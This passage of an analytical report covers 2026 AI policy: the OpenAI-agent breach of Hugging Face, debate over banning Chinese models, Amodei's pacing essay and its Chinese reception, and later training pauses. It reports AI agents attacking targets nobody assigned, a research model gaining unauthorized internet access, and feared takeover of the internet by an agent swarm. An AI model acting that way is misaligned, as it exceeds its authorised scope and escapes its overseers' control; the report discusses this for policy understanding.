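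Fortune made the largest claim two days before Guancha wrote anything, and the *Global Times* cited Reuters for "rein in," so the exaggeration did not originate in Chinese propaganda. Delangue himself was less precise in August than his company's written account had been in July. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) quotes him telling CBS that "we defended ourselves with an open model."

A podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations went further and credited the country itself, saying that China had "actually helped to maintain cybersecurity in this instance." Hugging Face had downloaded a file and run it on its own computers. Nothing in either company's statement suggests that Zhipu, let alone the Chinese government, helped.

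### The version from Nvidia

In August, Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face had used the American chipmaker Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model (Quartz, 2026). Nvidia's involvement makes the rescue look less Chinese. The July disclosure had listed GLM-5.2 under Zhipu's label, perhaps to identify the model rather than the exact copy used.

State radio included this detail. Global News Radio quoted Delangue as saying that his company had used a derivative redistributed by Nvidia, not the original Chinese release. For him, the main strength of open models was that anyone could adapt them and run them independently. Guancha and the *Global Times* left the detail out, but they had published their articles before he gave these interviews, so the omission isn't evidence of an editorial choice.

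The radio broadcaster had a reason to keep the detail, because Delangue drew a conclusion from it that suited China. In the Chinese version, he says that even a model of Chinese origin is completely safe to use in the United States. That goes too far, because although running a model on American machines keeps data out of Chinese hands, a modified copy can inherit flaws from the original, as Colville found with "uncensored" versions of R1.

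The item's headline, which urges the United States not to 自废武功, is worded less carefully. This idiom from martial arts stories means destroying one's own fighting skills. The broadcaster attributes it to Delangue, who was speaking English. In the quotation that follows, he says that a ban would weaken the core abilities of cyber defenders, so the idiom is colorful but conveys his meaning. The short item omits his view, given in CBS News' *AI CEO on OpenAI's technology going rogue* (2026), that hacking by AI agents must stay illegal and that the companies creating the agents should be accountable for them.

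Coverage of Delangue's CNBC interview left out more of what he said. He told CNBC that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating on open models" and that he wouldn't be surprised if they led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. The next day, *Hugging Face CEO：中国正在赢得AI竞赛，而美国则在“各自为战”* (2026), from the technology site IT之家 (IT Home), said in its headline that China was winning the AI race, without limiting the claim to open models. Stan dropped the same qualification in the first sentence of her English article, but she pointed out that Delangue's view suits a company whose business is hosting open models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face's site over the previous year.

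### One breach, two arguments about openness

Delangue took the breach as proof that defenders need open models. He wrote on X that secrecy was not the answer and that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" needed powerful models without restrictions. OpenAI included a similar remark from him in its own statement, that no company working in secret would solve AI safety. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that attackers gain an advantage when safety rules bind only legitimate defenders.

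The same facts support a warning about open models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with little human help. Once an open-weight model can do the same, anyone will be able to run it unmonitored. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it accepted real attack commands, and it would presumably accept them from a criminal too. Olejnik himself expected the gap to widen as open models without safeguards became more powerful.

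The breach is only indirect evidence for this warning. It shows what future open models may be able to do, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, and OpenAI had lowered their defenses. When Amodei used the breach as a warning in September, he was also arguing from what had happened at a closed lab.

The evidence for the defenders' argument is more direct, but it comes from one company with skilled staff and enough computing power to run a large model. A closed lab could also solve the problem of refusals by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted users after the breach, and Kothari similarly recommended basing access on who is asking.

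Advance approval would not solve the confidentiality problem. To use a hosted model, Hugging Face would have had to send the attacker's data and any credentials in the log to an outside company, at a time when nobody at Hugging Face knew that an American lab was responsible for the attack. Avoiding that disclosure is a good reason to want a model of one's own, whatever country it comes from.

Delangue's complaint about "a few selected" defenders also applies to Claude Mythos Preview, since the head start Anthropic wanted to give defenders in April helps only the partners it chose. Guancha ended its report with a post by Thomas Wolf, another founder of Hugging Face, who wrote that a company under attack needs near-frontier tools within hours or minutes, not an application form for a closed program. Chinese readers have more reason than Wolf to object, since Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese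 companies. For those companies, an open model may be the only one available in an emergency, whatever DeepSeek's or Zhipu's motives for releasing it.

### The debate over banning Chinese models

On July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the breach, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by copying an American model, Fortune (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared using such models to using stolen goods, according to Guancha, and SiliconANGLE reported that he raised the possibility of sanctions on the labs. By July 28 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) explained that one aim was to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident.

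The breach gave opponents of a ban on Chinese models an example of a Chinese model helping an American victim. Sherman (2026) made their argument most carefully in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. He accepted that Chinese models could contain backdoors and that they hurt American competitors, but asked officials to judge models by how they perform in particular uses, not by country of origin.

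Much of the industry also opposed a ban, often with an interest in the outcome. Nvidia's chief executive says in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and by December it was buying Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). Microsoft and Palantir joined Nvidia in a letter defending open-weight models. The *Global Times* reported a separate appeal from almost 200 Silicon Valley companies. It could make most of its case against American restrictions by quoting Americans.

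The closed labs' position was less clear. Axios counted OpenAI and Anthropic among the labs lobbying Washington to shut out Chinese models. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune on July 23 that he did not support a ban, and Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated one on open-weight models. Both companies had accused Chinese labs of distillation, but a lab can want action against copying without wanting to ban every Chinese model.

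Sherman's example is weaker than it appears. Hugging Face might have found another open model, and Sherman wrote before Delangue mentioned Nvidia. A ban on downloads from Chinese labs might have left Nvidia's version of the Chinese model available, in which case Hugging Face could have done what it did. A ban that also covered American derivatives would have prevented this, but officials would then have to decide how much an American company must change a Chinese model before the ban no longer applies.

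## Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His post on X had 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it nine days later. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down and the US government to keep advanced chips from China. The Chinese foreign ministry had responded by September 14.

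### The danger and the three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had given them and behaved, he writes, like a "fanatically devoted collective." He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that strayed as far from its makers' intentions could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

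The call was a change of position. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, an annotated Spanish translation, recalls that in January Amodei had thought it basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on. Amodei says he saw little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

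Amodei writes that "pacing" means companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. It does not mean halting training. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

First, each frontier lab would admit outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, and give them access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever other labs did. *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026), a summary on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), adds that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers. They could publish important findings, and the company could remove material only for narrow reasons such as security, law or trade secrets.

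Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. The summary on 新浪网 gives an example of a checkpoint: if a model can break out of common test environments, its maker must show that the model is under control before releasing it. Competitors who agree to slow down look like a cartel, so Amodei wants a narrow exemption from American antitrust law.

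Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. According to the same summary, Amodei describes four levels of agreement, from easiest to hardest:

- a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as biological weapons, which he considers possibly achievable
- common tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear arms and places at the edge of what is possible
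- a full pause, which he thinks almost unrealistic in the short term because each side would have too much to gain by cheating

### The American lead

Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation, but he also wants to keep China behind. Shultz (2026) quotes the main passages in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei argues that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American labs slow down by more than that, he says, projects associated with the party will pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American companies "are carefully preventing," and even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

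*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" in order to protect the lead. He also wanted action against chip smuggling, remote use of data centers outside China, and unauthorized distillation.

These demands are closely connected to the slowdown. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does too, and China won't. Amodei's way around this, as in his 2025 ChinaTalk interview, is to use the American lead to slow down alone. But the lead was short. The summary on 新浪网 cites a September index on which the Chinese model Kimi K3 was roughly 4 to 10 months behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which he could get only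 if China also slowed down or chip controls lengthened the lead. In May, Anthropic had asked for a lead of about the same length, 12 to 24 months.

The May paper never said that Anthropic would use a lead to slow down, and the September essay answers that objection. But Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Slowing down shrinks a lead, so the US can slow down and stay ahead only if the slowdown is quite short or China is slowed too. Critics who said that his plan depended on holding China back understood it correctly.

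Amodei's contrast between careful American labs and reckless Chinese ones is weaker. Shultz objects that he offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. There is some evidence that Chinese labs give this risk low priority, as Graylin found in Shanghai and as the small number of published safety tests suggests. But the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks is odd in an essay prompted by an American lab's failure to prevent them.

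### Agreement from the labs, rejection from the president

Sam Altman replied within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) points out that Musk gave up nothing by saying this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, though "more cautiously," according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026).

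Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the dissenter. But Huang spoke two days before Amodei's essay came out, so he was not replying to it.

Of these answers, only Altman's included a specific commitment that outsiders could check, and it covered the evaluators, not the slowdown. Grech noted on September 17 that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the proposal since President Trump attacked it.

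While in Ireland, Trump had rejected the idea of pacing AI development, saying it would give China an advantage and blaming unnamed "negative forces." On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." David Sacks, the White House adviser who had earlier accused Anthropic of scaring people away from open models, called the proposal the "DMV" of AI, according to the summary on 新浪网. Americans associate the DMV, which issues driving licenses, with long lines.

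Other Americans distrusted Amodei's motives more than his plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. He also doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate control of AI at Anthropic.

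Trump denounced the essay within two days, which makes it harder for anyone in Beijing to see it as part of a coordinated American strategy. But his reason was that slowing down would help China, so a Chinese official could easily think that Trump and Amodei disagree only about how best to keep the United States ahead.

### Which ministry answered

English-language reports attributed comments on Amodei's essay to two different Chinese ministries. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, names the foreign ministry. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked about the essay at his regular press conference on September 14 and said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Stan's article in the Next Web,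 published the same day, attributes a comment on the essay to the commerce ministry.

The Associated Press documents the foreign ministry's response, giving the speaker, the occasion and his words. The commerce ministry had at least commented on a related subject. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarizes coverage in the *Global Times*, reports that the ministry had rejected American claims that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan may have connected that statement to the essay by mistake, or the ministry may have commented on both, so Guo's answer is the better evidence of the official position.

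Guo's response was also fairly mild. In the words the Associated Press quotes, he objected to fearmongering and confrontation but did not reject outside evaluators, common safety tests or a slower pace of development. Castillo and Chan also mention that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage "AI security risks." The Chinese word was presumably 安全, which can mean either "security" or "safety," so he may have meant safety as well.

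The headline that ABC News and others put on the Associated Press story accurately attributed the response to "Beijing", a reasonable word for a ministry. It described the essay less accurately, reporting that Amodei wanted to curb China's AI development but not that he also wanted American labs to slow down. The headline of a later version, Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026), has the same gap, though both versions of the story mention the global slowdown in their first sentence.

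### How a newspaper comment became "Beijing"

The harsher language came from the *Global Times*. On Sunday, before the foreign ministry said anything, the newspaper published a 快评 (*kuaiping*), a quick commentary on the news. Castillo and Chan called it an "editorial," an understandable mistake because English-language newspapers have no exact equivalent of a *kuaiping*. A quick commentary carries less weight than the newspaper's editorials, which give its considered view and appear under a separate label, 社评 (*sheping*).

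Stan went further with a headline that "Beijing" had called the plan a "Cold War script." Nothing in Guo's quoted answer resembles that phrase, which is much closer to the newspaper's commentary. An American official who saw only the headline would have thought that the Chinese government had dismissed a slowdown as Cold War politics. Guo, the government's spokesman, had given a vaguer answer that left more room for talks.

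The commentary is good evidence that the authorities tolerated the criticism, but not that any ministry had decided to refuse Amodei's proposals.

The comparison with the Cold War also appeared outside Chinese state media. The Decoder had already called Amodei's June essay a Cold War playbook in a headline. Shultz, writing for an American newsletter, accused him of "agitating for an AI Cold War."

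Global Times published its longer English article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), on Monday. It begins with Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and his demands for restrictions on China, both of which are in the essay. But the headline and opening sentence reduce a plan for slowing the whole industry to a set of measures against one country, and the headline presents a commercial motive as established fact.

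The article relied on Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, found Amodei's proposals biased and contradictory. Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, was more careful. He saw safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests as mixed together, and suggested that competition from Chinese open models might explain Amodei's demands. It also cited American critics, including Palihapitiya.

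ChinaTechNews made the criticism look broader than it was. The *Global Times* attributed the words "inappropriate," "hostile" and "groundless" to "an expert," but ChinaTechNews attributed them in its summary to "critics," in a paragraph about both Western and Chinese experts. Western critics attacked Amodei mostly for seeking power or profit.

### From "pace" to "brake"

The English verb "to pace" can mean either holding back or keeping to a chosen speed, so translators had to choose between the two. The earliest Chinese example here is a post by the blogger 瓦砾村夫 on Sina (新浪网), which appeared about an hour after the essay. Four days later, the technology site DoNews published a skeptical column, *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* ("AI Is the Nine Yin Manual, but Dario Amodei Is Not Wang Chongyang"). Guancha's headline of September 15 expressed the whole proposal as a noun.

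| Where | Wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Blogger on 新浪网, the title | 放缓前沿的节奏 | Slow the rhythm of the frontier |
| Summary on 新浪网, Amodei's plan | 减速; 三步刹车 | Slow down; three-step brake |
| Summary on 新浪网, Altman's reply | 为前沿设定节奏 | Set a rhythm for the frontier |
| DoNews, Amodei's proposal | 主动放缓 | Voluntarily slow down |
| DoNews, Altman's reply | 给前沿定节奏 | Set a rhythm for the frontier |
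| Guancha | AI降速论 | The "AI slowdown" thesis |
| Puel | frenar | Brake |

"Slow down" is a good translation because Amodei says in the most prominent sentence of his essay that labs must "slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and English headlines used "slowdown." "Brake" is stronger because a brake can stop a car. But the Chinese summary that uses it also quotes Amodei explaining that slowing down doesn't mean an end to training.

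"Set a rhythm" is closer to the English verb but loses the idea of going slower. Both the summary and DoNews use it for Altman's statement, but use a word that means slowing down for Amodei's. Altman had repeated Amodei's phrase, but in Chinese he seems to agree to something milder. "Set a rhythm" can also suggest that American labs will set the tempo and everyone else must follow, though none of these writers says so.

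In Guancha's headline, the suffix 论 (*lun*) means a theory or thesis. Chinese writers often attach it to foreign ideas they reject, as in the "China threat theory" (中国威胁论), so the suffix makes the proposal sound slightly doubtful.

None of these choices makes Amodei sound more hostile to China than he does in English. If anything, the first Chinese readers saw a friendlier version. The blogger translated Amodei's X post introducing his essay. The post mentions the three steps and Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, but not China or chips.

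Some coverage also made the danger sound more certain than Amodei had. He wrote that his "worry" was that a more capable swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The headline on 新浪网 omits his conditions and says that AI is "evolving itself" and may take over the entire internet in that time. The body of the article quotes him correctly but calls the worry a fairly specific prediction. The exaggeration occurred in both languages, as Castillo and Chan also wrote that he had "predicted" it.

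### A gift or a trap

Chinese commentators disagreed more than the *Global Times* coverage suggests. Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor and one of China's best-known nationalist writers, granted that Amodei was sincerely motivated by safety. An article on the business site Huxiu called the proposal a trap for China.

Leavy (2026), a British commentator, reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, siding with Trump, who had said that "whoever wins AI, wins." Neither "gift" nor "trap" fits Amodei's text well. A gift would require American labs to slow down until China overtook them, and Amodei explicitly limits the slowdown to prevent that. "Trap" describes the likely result better, because China would probably stay behind if both countries limited the pace of AI development while the United States continued to withhold chips. But a trap is usually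 hidden, and Amodei published the restrictions together with the offer.

In a DoNews column, She Zongming accepts Amodei's warning but rejects him as the person to act on it. She Zongming compares advanced AI to the Nine Yin Manual, a book of martial arts secrets that fighters kill one another to get in a novel by Jin Yong. A master, Wang Chongyang, ends the fighting by winning a contest for the book, then locks it away and forbids his own disciples to study it. He can do this because others respect his skill and character, he doesn't make money from the book, and the rival schools accept him as a neutral judge.

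In She's view, Amodei fails this test. She considers the American executives' fears very reasonable, but objects that Amodei sells the manual. Karpf's objection is much the same. This is a good argument against letting Anthropic run the system, but a weaker one against the first step, in which people from outside the company do the checking. The columnist could reply that someone still has to choose those people.

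She Zongming's column is a little misleading when it says that Amodei called on AI companies around the world to slow down. Under his plan, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and Chinese labs would be included only through agreements between governments. A Chinese developer who felt invited by the column might feel excluded after reading Amodei's essay.

Guancha criticized both those who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up, arguing that they treat technology as an end in itself and forget the value of people. The article hardly engages with Amodei's proposals, but it shows that a nationalist site could discuss his essay without making China's rivalry with America the main subject.

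The anonymous summary on 新浪网 is the fullest of these Chinese accounts. It passed through at least two other Chinese publications before reaching the portal, so its readers may be numerous. It groups the objections into five kinds:

- The plan may help large labs write rules that keep out smaller ones.
- If labs choose their own evaluators, the result may be "compliance theater with better seats."
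- The threat of AI hacking is a reason to build defenses faster.
- If America slows down, the frontier will move to places that American law doesn't reach.
- The plan has no dates, no definition of "slow" and no way to verify a slowdown.

The last objection is the strongest. Amodei proposes evaluators to check what labs do, but nobody can judge whether a lab has slowed down enough until someone specifies how much is enough. Whether a coordinated slowdown would break American competition law was also unresolved. According to the summary, OpenAI had asked Congress about this that week.

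The summary treats Amodei's motives more carefully than most American commentary does. It says he may sincerely believe in the danger and also benefit from rules he helps to write. It adds that critics do not need to prove bad faith, because a system of honest people can still concentrate power.

It also reports the rivalry with China, which most Chinese articles on Amodei's January essay had left out. It explains that democracies can slow down only if the American lead is large enough, and it repeats the criticism that China would have to slow down more so that America could keep its lead. But it refers to "authoritarian governments" without naming the Communist Party, and neither its account of the three steps nor its passage on China mentions the demand to withhold chips, which is the plan's main method of enforcement.

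### Liu Shengyu's post

DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu (刘胜与) published the WeChat post in which he said he had no choice but to join the AI race on September 13, after the company released a new model. The South Korean site iNews24 dates the post to September 14 and reports that it had more than 100,000 views within two days.

Liu writes kernels, the programs that run calculations efficiently on AI chips. He expected AI to match his skill at writing them within six months to a year. In Zhang's translation, he describes two possible futures. In one, AI makes everyone richer and society approaches communism. He stopped there, joking that he was afraid the post would not get past the censors. In the other, which he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies control most resources and everyone else makes do with feeble AI.

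Liu then asked readers to guess which future they would get if Anthropic always had the best AI. "To put it dramatically," he wrote, that would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies." Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, and it is indefensible, though Liu did warn that he was exaggerating. The next day Liu wrote that he had not meant the post as a complaint about Anthropic and that the views were his own.

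The Korean report used the comparison in its headline but reversed part of Liu's argument. It said Liu feared a dystopia if a few companies "such as DeepSeek" controlled AI. In Zhang's translation, Liu presents DeepSeek as the company that might prevent that dystopia, because it gives its models away.

Liu's post is weaker evidence about the essay than its timing suggests, because he doesn't mention pacing, evaluators or chips in the passages that Zhang and iNews24 quote. He was writing about his own work and who should own AI, and he used Anthropic as an example of the wrong owner.

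Liu's reasoning is nevertheless close to Amodei's. Each man thinks stopping alone would only hand the future to someone he distrusts. But Liu wants to give the best AI to everyone, while Amodei wants to keep it from an authoritarian state. An open release would also get around Amodei's plan.

Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu in the comments on his post and on the forums Zhihu and Xiaohongshu. Some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist," and others dismissed Amodei's warnings as an old scare story. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically. The post was still online on September 18, and DeepSeek had neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it. Commenters are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers, but the sympathetic coverage suggests that Liu had expressed a common feeling.

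### Zhang's explanation of Chinese distrust

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang argues that many Chinese readers find it hard to accept how strongly Americans such as Amodei believe what they say. She describes talking to a Chinese man at a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer. He read research papers, traveled widely and had worked around AI for years. She explained that Amodei prefers democracy to dictatorship and expects AI to multiply national power, so he wants democracies to dominate AI. The man was baffled and asked, "It's this straightforward?" He wanted to know what else there was.

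Political analysts in Beijing are one of two groups that Zhang distinguishes. They read the same posts and papers as their American counterparts, but explain them using company accounts and opinion polls. They also look for a coordinated plot against China, a habit Zhang traces to the Maoist decades. She thinks their methods are sound, but that they miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and that Americans fight among themselves.

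The Chinese technologists used to be more trusting. They believed that they and their American colleagues shared a hope for technology and a practical interest in business. Now they are furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Zhang is especially worried that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to think that only hostility to China motivates those researchers.

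Her account explains how two groups can distrust Amodei for nearly opposite reasons. Analysts who look at company accounts think he believes too little of what he says. Angry engineers think he means what he says about China and adds the rest for appearance. The analysts might trust him more if safety cost him money, but proof that he is sincere would increase the engineers' distrust.

The explanation is less convincing as an account of a specifically Chinese reading. Karpf and Palihapitiya also looked at Anthropic's commercial interests, and a Maoist past cannot explain why they did. There are also Chinese exceptions. Hu Xijin accepted that Amodei was sincere, as Guancha's Xinzhi Observatory column had during the dispute with the Pentagon. Zhang herself says she is describing a tendency, and her best evidence concerns engineers.

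### How much comes from the essay

Even a Chinese reader with no prior distrust of Amodei could conclude that he wants China to stay behind, because he says so and asks for specific measures to bring it about. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, lists terms he used, including "authoritarian," "grave danger" and "militarily existential." The writer, a freelance policy adviser, doubts that China will negotiate after such descriptions. Governments do negotiate with people who insult them, but Amodei's language gave Chinese officials an easy reason to talk about his tone and ignore his proposals.

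Amodei's central claim about China is also open to challenge on its merits. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors. Readers in Beijing could ask the same questions without being hostile to Anthropic.

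Two *Global Times* articles provide a rough test of whether the passages on China made the difference. On September 10, two days before the essay, the newspaper reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report relayed the warning from Axios in a neutral tone (translated in Cowhig, 2026). Three days later, the newspaper attacked Anthropic's chief executive, who had by then combined a similar warning with demands for measures against China. The comparison isn't exact, because the first article was a news report and the second a commentary. But it fits what happened in January, when Chinese summaries without those demands were much friendlier to him.

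The charge that Amodei was acting for profit depends much more on what readers already believed. Nothing in the essay shows that he was, and critics relied on much the same evidence as in June, mainly Anthropic's coming share sale and its competition with cheap Chinese models.

The engineers were also angry about Anthropic's earlier actions. It had barred Chinese-owned companies from its services, accused Chinese labs of copying its models, and hidden a check for Chinese users in its programming tool. People who remembered those measures saw the essay as confirming what they already thought of the company.

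The hostile reading is therefore mostly fair about what Amodei wants from China, but its account of his motives is mostly unproven. It also neglects Anthropic's promise to give outsiders badges and the right to publish what they found, the one part of the essay that placed a burden on the company. A company that only wanted to appear careful would have good reason to avoid such scrutiny. OpenAI made the same promise, and Chinese labs could do so without accepting the rest of the plan.

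Even so, the evaluators could reassure Beijing only about safety. METR can report whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, but a Chinese official could not learn from those reports whether the time gained was also helping the American military. To find that out, the official would have to trust an American organization.

Outside China's government and state media, the response was less hostile than the headlines suggested. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, finds that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like Americans, were skeptical of the calls for a slowdown but did not reject them. This finding fits She Zongming, who shared Amodei's fears but objected to him acting as the judge, better than it fits the comments under Liu's post.

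## The training delay and capability limits announced in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven weeks after calling for the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked frontier labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In September, according to Guancha, David Sacks had said that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous. Anthropic had now done a little of what he suggested, so the delay is a good test of whether a lab can convince people who distrust it that it is showing restraint.

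### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. He says that no incident prompted the decision and that the company might wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

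Smaller research projects continued. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical staff from jobs such as pretraining to alignment, security and monitoring.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. He wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, so that AI can't speed up its own development faster than people can follow. The law would also require outside testing and let the government block the training of models whose safeguards had fallen behind their abilities.

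Some coverage confused the training delay with a separate pause on releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was "pausing the release of its latest AI model." Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, but it made that decision separately and will reverse it when its filters against misuse improve. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hadn't yet begun to pretrain. The Associated Press got this right in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

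Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He said his September plan sought to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names three bills that Amodei supports for restraining China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei's essay is therefore another mixed message, although this time Anthropic had also taken some steps itself.

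### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits

OpenAI had already paused training twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

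OpenAI described the second pause and its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The September pause was shorter than Anthropic's delay but covered more of the company's most advanced work. It is weaker evidence of restraint, though, because a lab that cared only about its own security would also stop to fix a leak. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay, which would be stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm it.

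The November 30 proposal is about the whole industry. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to prove its safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding." *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also describes safeguards before each increase in AI intelligence.

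A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, and raises *e* to the power of that average. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreed limit would presumably be a minimum that labs promise not to go below.

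Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious, and would matter to a Chinese lab asked to accept the limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab that had reached the floor could keep improving its models.

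### How much time the delay buys

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He reasoned that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay held up all of Anthropic's work, the company would lose between 12 and 23 percent of such a lead over China.

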